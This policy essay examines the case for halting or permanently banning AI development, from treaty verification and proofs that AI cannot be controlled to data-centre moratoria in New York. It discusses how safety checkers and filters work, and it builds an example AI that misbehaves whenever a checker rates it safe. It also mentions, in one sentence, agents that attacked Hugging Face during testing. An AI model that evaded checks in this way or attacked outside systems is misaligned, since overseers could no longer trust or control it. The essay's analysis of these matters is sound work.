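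Krueger asks how the United States and China could check an agreement that allowed some AI work and banned the rest. Each would have to know where the other's chips were and what they were computing. A list of approved models would not be enough, because a company could use an approved model to do research on a stronger one. If inspectors approved individual requests instead, someone could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. The two countries would also have to agree on safety tests, but no existing tests can show that an AI won't "go rogue", and each country would prefer tests that favoured its own systems.

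He worries most about how quickly a country could break the agreement. Training a stronger model might take months, but adapting an existing one might take days, which would leave very little time for diplomacy. He therefore wants a treaty to dismantle the supply chain that makes AI chips. A country trying to cheat would have to rebuild it first, which would probably give the others years to respond without going to war.

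This is a good argument about enforcement, because it is easier to check that a factory has closed than to check what millions of chips are doing. But Krueger explicitly sets aside the political difficulty of getting countries to agree, which may be the greatest difficulty. Closing the factories would also hurt many people who have no part in the race to superintelligence.

Krueger claims that "stopping is too hard, so we should regulate instead" is not a coherent position. One reader objected that a rule can be harder to enforce and still be the better choice if it preserves enough of AI's benefits. Krueger would reply that benefits don't matter if the rule fails to prevent extinction. That is right if the rule would fail completely, but not if it would only be somewhat less reliable than a stop. Someone who thinks regulation would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, and a full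 stop would reduce it to 1 per cent, could reasonably choose either.

His plan also makes it harder to end the halt. If researchers found a convincing way to make superintelligence safe, developers would still have to wait years for the industry to rebuild its factories. And without advanced chips, researchers might find it much harder to test whether the method worked.

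## The case for a permanent ban

The case for a pause depends on what people don't yet know about making AI safe, so a discovery could end it. A permanent ban needs a reason that no such discovery could remove. One possible reason is that the discovery can't be made. The others have little to do with safety and would apply even to a perfectly obedient machine. It might leave people without work or power, people might mistreat it, or making such a mind might be wrong in itself.

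Campaigners often combine these reasons. Stop AI mentions extinction, mass unemployment, lost purpose and the end of democracy within the first few paragraphs of its proposal. But the reasons would justify banning different machines, and some would justify only a pause.

### Proof that it will stay safe forever

Stop AI says it makes no sense to build AGI, even to cure cancer, without proof that it will "stay safe forever" and never want something that leads to our extinction. It says no experiment could provide this proof, so it concludes that nobody should ever build AGI.

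No experiment can show that an AI will stay safe forever, but the same is true of a bridge, a vaccine or an airliner. Aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is very strict but not zero. Vaccine trials last months or a few years, so they can't rule out a harm that would appear after fifty. Anyone who consistently applied Stop AI's standard of proven permanent safety would have to give up nearly all technology.

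Stop AI's best reply is that these failures leave survivors. When an airliner crashes, investigators find out why and manufacturers change the design, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. That is a good reason for a stricter standard, but not for an impossible one. Before CERN started its largest particle collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. This was very strong evidence that the collider was safe, though it didn't prove that nothing could ever go wrong.

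No superintelligence has ever existed, and no theory predicts how one would behave. Because extinction is irreversible, this uncertainty justifies demanding much better evidence of safety than developers have now. But that is an argument for a pause until they have such evidence, rather than for a permanent ban.

A ban also fails this standard. Nobody can prove that humanity will stay safe forever without AGI, since a war or an engineered disease might kill everyone. If neither choice can be proved safe, we have to compare their risks. A ban has the advantage that a legislature can repeal it, whereas extinction is irreversible. That favours stopping while the danger is unclear, but it doesn't justify ruling out a repeal.

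Some opponents of a halt start from much the same premise as Stop AI. Marketing AI Institute reports that Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, objected to a proposed prohibition on superintelligence by asking how anyone could prove it safe without first building it. Ball sees this as a flaw in the proposal, while Stop AI would be content with a permanent halt. Both overlook that engineers also learn about a machine from its parts, from weaker versions and from mathematics.

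Only a system able to overpower humanity could cause the extinction that Stop AI fears. The proposal bans AGI as well as superintelligence because Stop AI expects AGI to turn into superintelligence quickly, and the proposal's compute cap would ban far more than those two. In January 2026, Stop AI called on its Bluesky profile for a permanent global ban on superintelligence alone, which fits the extinction argument better.

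### Whether anyone could control it

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2022) makes the stronger claim, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, that people will fail to find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible". If he is right, no amount of research would make the ban unnecessary.

One of his arguments is a regress. To control a superintelligence, people would need a mechanism at least as intelligent as the system it controls. That mechanism would itself be a superintelligence, so they would have to control it first, and so on without end. The weak point is the assumption that a controller has to be as intelligent as what it controls, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A powerful computer can take years to find the two prime numbers whose product is a certain very large number, but anyone with a laptop can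 multiply them to confirm the answer. However, people might have no easier way to check a plan for running an economy than to carry it out and see what happened. So the regress is not inevitable, but something like it could arise for the tasks that matter most.

Yampolskiy also contrasts narrow and general systems. A program that plays noughts and crosses can make only a finite number of mistakes, so its programmers can find and correct them all. Nobody can do that for a general system, which can make mistakes in any domain. This is why he thinks developers can make narrow AI safe, and why his argument supports a ban on superintelligence but not on all AI. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* reports his later view as a call to stop developing AI, which is much broader than this argument justifies.

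Yampolskiy sets a very high bar for control. Someone in complete control of an intelligent system could, for example, set its IQ between 70 and 80 or remove its ability to remember faces. By that standard nobody controls a dog, a child or an army, although people live fairly safely with all three. Yampolskiy accepts that "safer" AI is possible but thinks only complete safety is enough when extinction is at stake. Stop AI uses the same standard, and no course of action meets it.

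Finally, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who say the problem is solvable, and notes that nobody has proved that it is. It is fair to demand that proof from companies that want to build superintelligence, but the lack of one doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved the impossibility from stated axioms or merely "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish the first, but much of what he offers is evidence for the second. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* therefore goes too far in citing his paper as the reason we "now know" there is no solution.

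Stephen Fry's appeal to the definition of superintelligence doesn't settle the matter either, because the definition Hardin published with his comment covers only what such a system can do, not whether people could control it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Part of the case against control rests on mathematical proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues explain the main result in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). The result follows from a theorem about computer programs that Henry Rice published in 1953.

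Suppose somebody writes a checker, a program that can read the code of any AI and correctly determine whether it will always behave well. Somebody else could then write an AI that runs a copy of the checker on the AI's own code, misbehaves if the result is "safe", and behaves well if the result is "unsafe". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can classify every possible AI correctly.

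Similar results continue to appear. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) offers a proof that no universal procedure can certify advanced AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", meaning that none can simultaneously avoid all mistakes, recognise every safe system, and finish in a reasonable time. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title.

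However, people who want to avoid extinction only need a test that never passes a dangerous system and passes at least one useful one. The theorems don't rule out such a test. It might reject 99 out of 100 safe designs, which would frustrate developers, but it would protect everyone else just as well as a test that recognised every safe system.

Melo and colleagues draw this more hopeful conclusion themselves. They suggest building AI from parts already proved safe, so that the proof covers the whole. They also describe a filter, a second program that checks the AI's output before it reaches the world and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. As long as the filter's checks are always correct and the AI always finishes its calculation, the combined system can't misbehave, even if the AI alone would.

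In practice both conditions are hard to meet. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every harmful output, because that would require a complete account of what people value. And an agent that works in a loop, using each result to decide on its next step, may never finish. Melo and colleagues would make it stop after a limited number of steps. Checking every case would be hopeless. A message of only 40 characters takes up 320 bits, so there are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, possible messages of that length, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

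A supporter of the ban can reply that any system simple enough to prove safe would be too limited to be superintelligent. Yampolskiy believes this and writes that "restricted intelligence cannot outperform". He may be right, but his claim doesn't follow from the fact that no checker works for every AI.

Someone who accepts that complete control is impossible may still not want a ban. The Cambridge researcher Haider accepts this and argues for spending resources on something other than pursuing complete containment. If Yampolskiy's claim were proved, his objection to superintelligence would be an objection in principle. On present evidence, it is better described as a contingent objection that he holds with great confidence. It supports a halt that may last a very long time, with a condition for lifting it if he turns out to be wrong.

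### A ban that would have to last forever

Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence reject a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, want to ban frontier development. But on a page of the book's website called *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say it can't and shouldn't.

They expect that researchers will eventually find more efficient ways of creating AI, or that some rogue group will get round the ban. Preventing both forever would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Stop AI requires AGI to stay safe forever, and its ban would also have to work forever. If the ban had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would be more likely than not to have failed after 69 years (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998).

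Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to use the halt to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, until researchers are good enough to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. This plan is speculative, and many people would object to it for other reasons, but it gives the halt a purpose and a possible end.

### Work and power under obedient AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if researchers learn to make every AI do exactly what its owner asks.

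They start by observing that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Consumers in rich countries can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to provide it, and because consumers have useful work of their own that lets them pay for it. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to keep people reasonably content. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

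AI that does these jobs better and more cheaply would weaken this dependence without anyone intending it, even if each AI followed its instructions. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Governments would find that AI officials were quicker and took no bribes. People could keep voting, but a state that no longer needed them would lose less by ignoring them.

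Taxing the machines' owners and sharing out the money could prevent poverty. American workers now earn about 60 per cent of the country's output, so if AI did all the work and the economy grew tenfold, about 6 per cent of the new output would replace everything they earn. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would shift power from citizens to the state, because citizens would depend on the government's payments and it would no longer depend on their taxes. They compare this to countries that live off oil, which can ignore their citizens for the same reason.

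Norway gives some reason for hope. It was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is, so good institutions can survive sudden wealth. But Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and run their own government, and there has never been a country where people did none of these things.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, since AI companies need paying customers and stable governments, and might ruin their own market if they made most people poor. This objection is weaker if people lose power but remain well off, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. The economy could then appear to flourish while fewer and fewer of its decisions reflected what people wanted.

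Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own, but they do not ask for a ban. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures. They consider the limits on AI stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries that restrain themselves may fall behind those that don't. Both problems apply at least as strongly to a ban, which would cost more than any of these limits. A ban might still be easier to police, as co-author David Krueger argues elsewhere.

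They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this loss of power. The lack of a plan supports a halt until there is one, but it supports a permanent ban only if no arrangement of ownership, law and government could ever work. They don't claim this, and they call for research into such arrangements. A different distribution of power would therefore answer their objection, if anyone could design one that lasted.

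A ban on superintelligence would also leave much of the danger in place. AI that merely matched people at most jobs, and cost less, could have the effects that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A ban meant to prevent those effects would have to cover AGI, and perhaps cheaper systems that could together replace most workers. Governments could instead allow development and restrict AI's use, for example by requiring that judges, ministers and soldiers be human.

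### Whether people need to be needed

Stop AI says that AGI will take most jobs and that people who enjoyed their work will lose their purpose in life, which is a separate harm from losing income or power. There is some evidence that losing work harms people in ways beyond lost income. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that its unemployed workers borrowed fewer library books, although they had far more time to read. But they were also poor and had no prospects, so we can't tell how they would have lived on a generous income in a society where nobody had to work.

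Chess suggests that people can keep valuing an activity that machines do better. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. A supporter of the ban could answer that chess was always a game, whereas a nurse or an engineer wants other people to need her work. But a job that the law reserved for her might feel like a charade if everyone knew that a machine would do it better.

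This version is an objection in principle, at least to AGI, because AGI could by definition do her job. Stop AI seems to have something similar in mind when it says that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". No safety finding could answer this objection, so it supports a permanent ban better than the demand for proof does. But it depends on a view about what makes life worth living that not everyone shares. Someone with a fatal disease may reasonably care more about a cure than about whether a human discovers it. To justify imposing a ban on that person too, its supporters would have to show that the loss of purpose would be widespread, severe and worse than the deaths AI could have prevented.

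### Machines that could suffer

The arguments so far concern AI's effects on people. The philosopher Beckers, in *AAAI*, considers how people might treat AI and concludes that humanity should not try to create a conscious one.

He addresses people who already believe that AI could become superintelligent and that it could suffer. If a machine can far exceed humans in a property such as intelligence, he sees no reason why it couldn't also far exceed them in suffering, which he calls *supersuffering*. Copies make it worse, because two identical systems aren't much more intelligent than one, but torturing both causes twice as much suffering.

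In one of his examples, from the television series *Black Mirror*, visitors to an attraction pay to electrocute a conscious hologram of a murderer. Each takes home a keychain with a copy that experiences the execution endlessly. A law could forbid this, but it would do less to prevent accidents, such as a programming error that caused billions of AIs to suffer before anyone noticed.

Beckers considers three reasons to take the risk anyway:

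- *Other human activities might also cause extreme suffering.* He replies that nothing we do can rule out extreme human suffering in the distant future, but we can certainly avoid AI suffering by never creating a conscious AI.
- *AI might also feel extreme pleasure.* He replies that causing suffering is worse than causing an equal amount of pleasure is good. Few people would press a button that had an even chance of breaking one stranger's leg or healing another's.
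- *People might benefit greatly.* He replies that we should count a machine's suffering equally with our own, and that the possible suffering is far larger than any likely benefit.

The first reply is weaker than it looks. We could also prevent the suffering of all future people by having no more children. Beckers rules this out because he considers human extinction unacceptable, so his different treatment of AI depends on his view that humanity must continue and conscious AI need not exist. Most people would agree, though they might wonder how well this fits with his insistence on counting both equally. The button example also depends on the odds. If the button had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a leg and otherwise healed one, most people would probably press it. Beckers doesn't estimate the odds for AI. He relies on the mere possibility of enormous suffering, a kind of reasoning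 Häggström distrusts when the probability is tiny.

He also says in a footnote that people could drop his conclusion if they found a method of developing conscious AI that was certain to avoid supersuffering. The ban he calls for therefore has a release condition, which makes it a pause in this report's terms. Because he requires certainty, the pause might be very long.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher whom Beckers draws on, wrote in 2013 that nobody should create or risk conscious suffering in machines "unless we have good reasons to do so". In 2021 he proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. A fixed date is easier to enforce than a requirement of certainty, but scientists might understand consciousness no better in 2050 than they do now.

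### Making AI both safe and well treated

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, add that making an AI safe might involve mistreating it. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers let her think she has escaped, to see what she does, and then erase her memory. They cause her stress and fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. For office work, they find her most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so they keep resetting her to that state. One stage of this takes just under two calendar years, but Emma experiences it as about 10 million years.

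If Emma were a person, this treatment would obviously be monstrous, and much of it is done to make her safe. A test of whether an AI would betray people may work only if the AI doesn't know it is being tested, so testing involves deception. Bradley and Saad describe ten wrongs of this kind, including confinement, brainwashing and destruction. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma had interests like ours would make her treatment hard to justify.

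Her makers might try to get her consent, but they would have to shape her values before she could give it, and they could not fully inform her while also deceiving her. They might pay her, but she would have no other employer to go to. Bradley and Saad conclude that avoiding both dangers would be "extremely challenging", though they say it is not impossible and do not claim it is unlikely. They suggest a global moratorium on systems more advanced than today's frontier models, at least until there is an adequate plan for dealing with both dangers. They also discuss milder measures, such as taxing systems that show signs of consciousness or banning certain designs.

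The argument from the AI's own interests thus supports a pause, but unlike the argument from extinction, it covers only systems that might be conscious or might matter morally for some related reason. Bradley and Saad include the second group because some philosophers think that having desires or goals could be enough to matter morally. This ban might cover a harmless emulation of a mouse's brain, but it would not cover a superintelligence that clearly had no interests of its own, however dangerous it was.

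A halt aimed at large models could also miss conscious machines. In the story about Emma, governments ban models more advanced than the best of 2030 after a series of disasters. Emma is a brain emulation, which doesn't count as a more advanced model under the ban's benchmarks, so her makers are obeying the law. A law to protect conscious machines would need a test for signs of consciousness, and scientists still disagree about what those signs are.

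### Objections to making such minds at all

One might object to a machine servant even if it were happy. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft from a 2020 paper by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers design it to want to fly into the sun to gather data, and it takes intense pleasure in doing so. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial, creating the probe would be wrong because it would lack self-respect. Bradley and Saad add that makers who fix a mind's values in advance may wrong it by giving it no chance to reflect on and change them.

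This is closer to an objection in principle, because making the servant more content would not answer it. But it applies only to conscious beings made for a trivial purpose or made unable to question their purpose. People could avoid both by making minds free to refuse. Few companies would pay to develop a worker that might resign, so the objection might stop most such projects in practice, but it doesn't show that creating a mind is always wrong.

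Some religious believers may think that only God should create minds. The Vatican's fullest statement on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), does not make this argument. It treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not a form of it. On that view, building a language model doesn't create a mind, so the objection doesn't apply. The document also describes technology as part of people's cooperation with God in perfecting creation. It does warn that people may make an idol of AI by looking to it for what they should seek in God, but they could heed that warning without banning any system.

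An older text, a story in the Babylonian Talmud, comes closer to describing the making of a mind. The scholar Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. Rava isn't condemned in the passage for creating the man. These two texts can't represent all religious thought, but they show that a believer doesn't have to regard trying to make a mind as forbidden.

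A believer who does think so has an in-principle objection that no safety finding would affect. It applies to machines with minds, whether or not they are powerful. She would have to explain why parents may create a mind but engineers may not. She could say that parents pass on life without designing it, though she might then also have to oppose some kinds of genetic selection. She would find it harder to persuade people who don't share her faith that the law should enforce her view.

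The ban on human reproductive cloning suggests that an appeal to dignity can persuade people of different faiths and of none. In its 1997 declaration on the human genome, UNESCO said that such cloning is contrary to human dignity and that states should not permit it. Many countries have banned it without setting a condition for lifting the ban. This is probably the closest precedent for a permanent ban on making a certain kind of mind. But many cloned animals die before or soon after birth, and nobody has yet made cloning safe for people, so we don't know whether dignity alone would keep the ban in place.

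## Halts demanded because of present harms

No government has yet imposed the kind of halt that PauseAI or Stop AI wants, but many have stopped construction of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. By March 2026 more than 100 American communities had passed moratoria on data centres, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). People there objected to higher electricity bills, lost farmland and strained water supplies. Although they chose a halt as the remedy, these are criticisms of how AI is being done, because a better-run industry could in principle deal with all of them.

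### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill for a national moratorium in March 2026, about six months before Sanders introduced his ban on superintelligence. They called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The harms Ocasio-Cortez cited were AI surveillance by the immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. She blamed all of them on the lack of federal law. She also spoke of the "existential harm" AI poses to society, but seems to have meant harms like these rather than extinction.

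The U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begins with sixteen findings, mostly quotations from technology executives and scientists. Ten are predictions or warnings, and six of those are about jobs. Only one gives a probability of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance". The other six findings record calls for regulation, a slowdown or a pause, including the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its October 2025 statement. One finding mentions that a Meta data centre in Louisiana will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, but none mentions household bills, the climate or subsidies.

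The moratorium would cover any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the sponsors don't define. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools its hardware with liquid. The second definition doesn't require any AI. Frontier, a government supercomputer in Tennessee that scientists use for physics and climate simulations, draws more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so the government couldn't upgrade it.

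Nobody could build or upgrade such a site, and builders would have to abandon half-finished ones. But companies could still train models in their existing data centres, and better methods would give them stronger models on the same machines. The bill would therefore pause the growth of AI's equipment. That would probably slow AI development a good deal after a few years, but it wouldn't stop it, so the bill isn't a halt demand in the strict sense.

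### What would end the federal moratorium

Building could resume only after Congress had passed laws that "ensure" eight things.

| What the laws would have to ensure | Whether people know how to do it |
|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release, so that they are safe and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" | For many ordinary products, yes; for superintelligence, no |
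| Policies to prevent job losses due to AI | Only in part |
| A share of the AI companies' wealth for the public | Yes, through taxes |
| No increase in consumers' utility bills | Mostly, by charging data centres for the power lines and plants they need |
| No worsening of climate change and no harm to the environment | In part, with low-carbon power, but any large building does some harm |
| A right for affected communities to approve or reject a data centre | Yes |
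| No government subsidies | Yes |
| Union jobs with strong labour standards | Yes |

The only reference to extinction in this list is the phrase "the future of humanity". Even for that risk, the government would review products before their release, which might be too late for a model that is dangerous during testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill also requires quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering eleven subjects that include water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but not which models the computers are training. This omission suggests that the bill is mainly about how data centres affect their workers and neighbours, rather than about preventing extinction.

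The conditions also differ in how hard they would be to meet. Congress could end subsidies quickly. Preventing job losses might mean paying for retraining, or it might mean that AI must never replace anyone, in which case the moratorium would probably be permanent. Because all eight conditions must be met together, a town that wanted a data centre with clean power, union labour and no subsidy would still have to wait until Congress had addressed job losses.

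A further clause keeps the moratorium in force until a law expressly ends it, so building would stay illegal even if Congress passed every reform on the list without also ending the moratorium. But a later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the eight conditions. In practice, the halt would end when a majority in Congress and the president wanted it to, and the conditions are what the sponsors hope to get in return.

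The bill would also ban exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. At first that would mean nearly every country, since the United States doesn't have such laws itself. The ban partly answers the objection that companies would build abroad. But the clause that ends the moratorium wouldn't end the export ban, so a French company might be unable to buy American chips years later because France had no law giving towns a veto over data centres.

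Congress has not passed the bill, and Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) found no sign of widespread support there for such restrictions.

### New York and other states

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. She ordered the state's environmental department to pause most permits for those that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as applications that the department had already declared complete, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Local governments can still issue their own permits. The halt lasts until the state has finished a study of how data centres affect energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Hochul's office said the study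 would take up to a year, but as Mondaq notes, the order sets no such limit.

Hochul's order covers large data centres regardless of what their computers do. It applies to one that only stores people's photographs, but not to a smaller, 40-megawatt one that trains a dangerous model.

In June the state legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and require them to produce their own energy. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by 23 November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and she had until the end of the year to decide.

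WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that after the moratorium, Hochul wants companies to build only in communities that want a data centre, and to pay those communities $1 million per megawatt. The town of East Fishkill passed its own three-year moratorium in June because of a proposed one-gigawatt data centre. At Hochul's rate, the developer would owe the town $1 billion, or more than $30,000 for each of its roughly 30,000 residents. That might change some minds, but it might not satisfy Josh Morgenthau, a farmer there whose water supply has run dry before, since he needs the water more than the money.

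Some people would oppose a data centre near them whatever the terms. In a September poll, 63 per cent of New York voters said they wouldn't want one near their part of the state even after the moratorium, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). They may doubt that the new rules will be good enough, or they may want data centres built elsewhere. Neither view implies that anyone should stop developing AI.

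Legislators in New Mexico are considering three remedies for much the same complaints. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) describes a moratorium that might last 18 months, a bill that would make data centres cover their own energy costs, and an outright ban, which only a handful of Democrats support. Micaela Lara Cadena proposed a moratorium in July. Some of its new supporters had backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre site for Oracle and OpenAI, and she suspects that they adopted the moratorium to weaken the rules that follow. One of them, Nathan Small, says he changed his position after hearing from constituents.

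State moratoria also do little to slow AI. The consultancy Rystad Energy forecasts in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that the United States will add 121 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2030. The next governor of Texas has promised a pause on permits that would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5 per cent of that. If the pauses last another year, the country would have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. The effect is small partly because only 16 per cent of the forecast capacity still needs approval. Rystad thinks that charging developers to reserve space on the grid will have a more lasting effect than pauses. Local moratoria will therefore probably do little to delay superintelligence.

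### Bans on particular uses

Governments can also ban one use of AI while allowing others. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited practices including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and using AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act bans selling or using systems for these purposes, but a company can still train as large a model as it likes, so this isn't a halt demand as defined here.

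Such a ban may still rest on an objection in principle. Some people object to emotion recognition because it works badly, and a better system might satisfy them. Others think employers should not monitor how workers feel, and would consider a more accurate system worse. They object to the use itself, which supports a permanent ban on that use but not a halt to AI.

On 24 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) mentions alarm over videos of teddy bears with chatbots inside them. The ban will end after five years whether or not anyone has made the toys safe. That may be long enough to find out whether such toys harm children, but the ban makes the harm harder to study because fewer children will have the toys.

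Four days earlier Hochul had vetoed a much milder measure, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that AI output may be inaccurate. She said it would have covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and might have violated free speech rights. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. So a narrow ban can be easier to pass than a broad reform, and a politician who chooses a ban isn't necessarily more hostile to AI than one who prefers rules.

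### Refusal in universities

Institutions can refuse to use AI without waiting for a law. In June 2025 the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and other academics, many of them in the Netherlands, wrote an open letter asking universities to stop adopting AI uncritically. They wanted universities to keep it out of their software and ban it from student assignments, as they ban purchased essays. In a later paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), they complained that companies had added chatbots to office software without asking staff or students, and that universities didn't treat rejecting AI as a legitimate choice.

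A university could resolve the complaint about office software by letting its staff decide whether to use it. The objection to AI in student assignments is harder to answer. Students write essays to learn to think through a subject, and a program that does the thinking for them defeats that purpose, however well its makers behave. The objection might not apply to some uses, such as a program that questions a student about her draft but doesn't write any of it.

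None of this requires AI companies to stop anything. A lecturer could ban chatbots from her course and still use AI to analyse telescope images, although Guest and colleagues would probably want her to consider that use carefully too. Refusal also restricts other people very little, because a student who wants to use a chatbot can do so outside the course. It therefore needs less justification than a law that binds everyone.

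### Stop AI's demands on present harms

After its demands about AGI, Stop AI lists present harms that it wants banned. It wants governments to ban an AI tool from a profession if most of the profession's members vote against the tool to preserve their jobs. It thinks every profession should ideally unionise so that it can hold such votes.

This would give workers a real say, which many practice critics want for them. But the people the profession serves would have no vote. If radiologists voted to ban a program that finds tumours they miss, some of their patients might die as a result. The Hollywood writers' contract of 2023 seems a better model, because it protects writers without banning AI outright.

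Stop AI also wants to ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text "entirely", and to destroy any that already exist. Its reasons include fraud, fake statements by politicians, pornography that uses real people's faces, and the use of artists' work without permission. Each of these could justify a narrower law. A total ban would also take away the synthetic voices that some people use after losing their own to illness, and it would end machine translation.

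Only one of its reasons, that people can no longer tell what is real, applies to all such material. Stop AI supports this by pointing out that its readers can't know whether AI wrote the proposal. But if readers can't tell, officials wouldn't know what to destroy either. They could still enforce the ban on making such material by shutting down the programs that generate it.

The group takes a more careful approach to biased software. It would ban AI in an area such as insurance claims only if the bias does more harm than the AI does good. If it applied the same test to generated media, it would presumably allow the synthetic voices and ban the fake pornography.

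### When a present harm justifies a halt

Stopping work has costs for people who have done nothing wrong, such as a builder who loses a contract or a patient who would have used a new tool. A contingent objection therefore has to meet four conditions before it justifies a halt:

1. *The harm is grave or hard to undo.* A company can refund an overcharge, so there is less need to stop everything while someone works out the right price.
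2. *Reform is blocked while the work continues.* This may be because the work creates facts that later rules can't easily change, or because the people who profit from it can prevent reform for as long as it goes on.
3. *No milder measure would do.* A halt that wouldn't prevent the harm either fails this condition too, since it is no better than the milder measure.
4. *The halt ends when its conditions are met.* Otherwise people whose complaint has been answered go on paying for it.

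The case for New York's moratorium is fairly strong. The harms are not catastrophic, but some would last, because a data centre and its power lines may operate for decades and an overused aquifer can take a long time to refill. The potential demand for power is also large. Data centre developers and other big electricity users had asked to connect about 12 gigawatts. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, so 12 could power nine million, roughly as many as the state has. Companies will probably never build much of what they proposed, but the state can't be sure which projects are serious.

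Reform would also be harder if work continued. If officials kept approving data centres while writing the standards, the largest projects might get permits before the standards took effect.

Only the condition about milder measures is in doubt. Jay Neveloff, a property lawyer quoted in Coen's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), said that any concern about safety "is easily addressed without a moratorium", but he doesn't say how in the quoted statement. The state could perhaps have issued permits to developers who agreed to meet any standards the state adopted later. That would have allowed construction to continue, but few lenders would finance a data centre without knowing how much water it could use.

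A new federal law addresses concerns about electricity bills with a milder measure than a moratorium. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that regulators will require new data centres to plan to pay for any increase in demand or build their own power sources. Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners* (2026) reports that regulators have until early March 2027 to revise their pricing policy and propose a rule, and must issue the final version within a year of publishing the proposal. New York may therefore lift its moratorium before the federal rule is final. The law also limits who can sue over environmental harm and shortens the time for doing so, which may leave communities with fewer ways to stop a project.

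Another objection is that data centres will move to states with looser rules, as one executive quoted by Higgins in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* expects. Even so, a state moratorium is a reasonable remedy for local harms, though a poor one for global harms. If a data centre moves from New York to Ohio, the New York farmer keeps his water, although an Ohio farmer may now have the same problem. But carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they come from, and so would a dangerous model.

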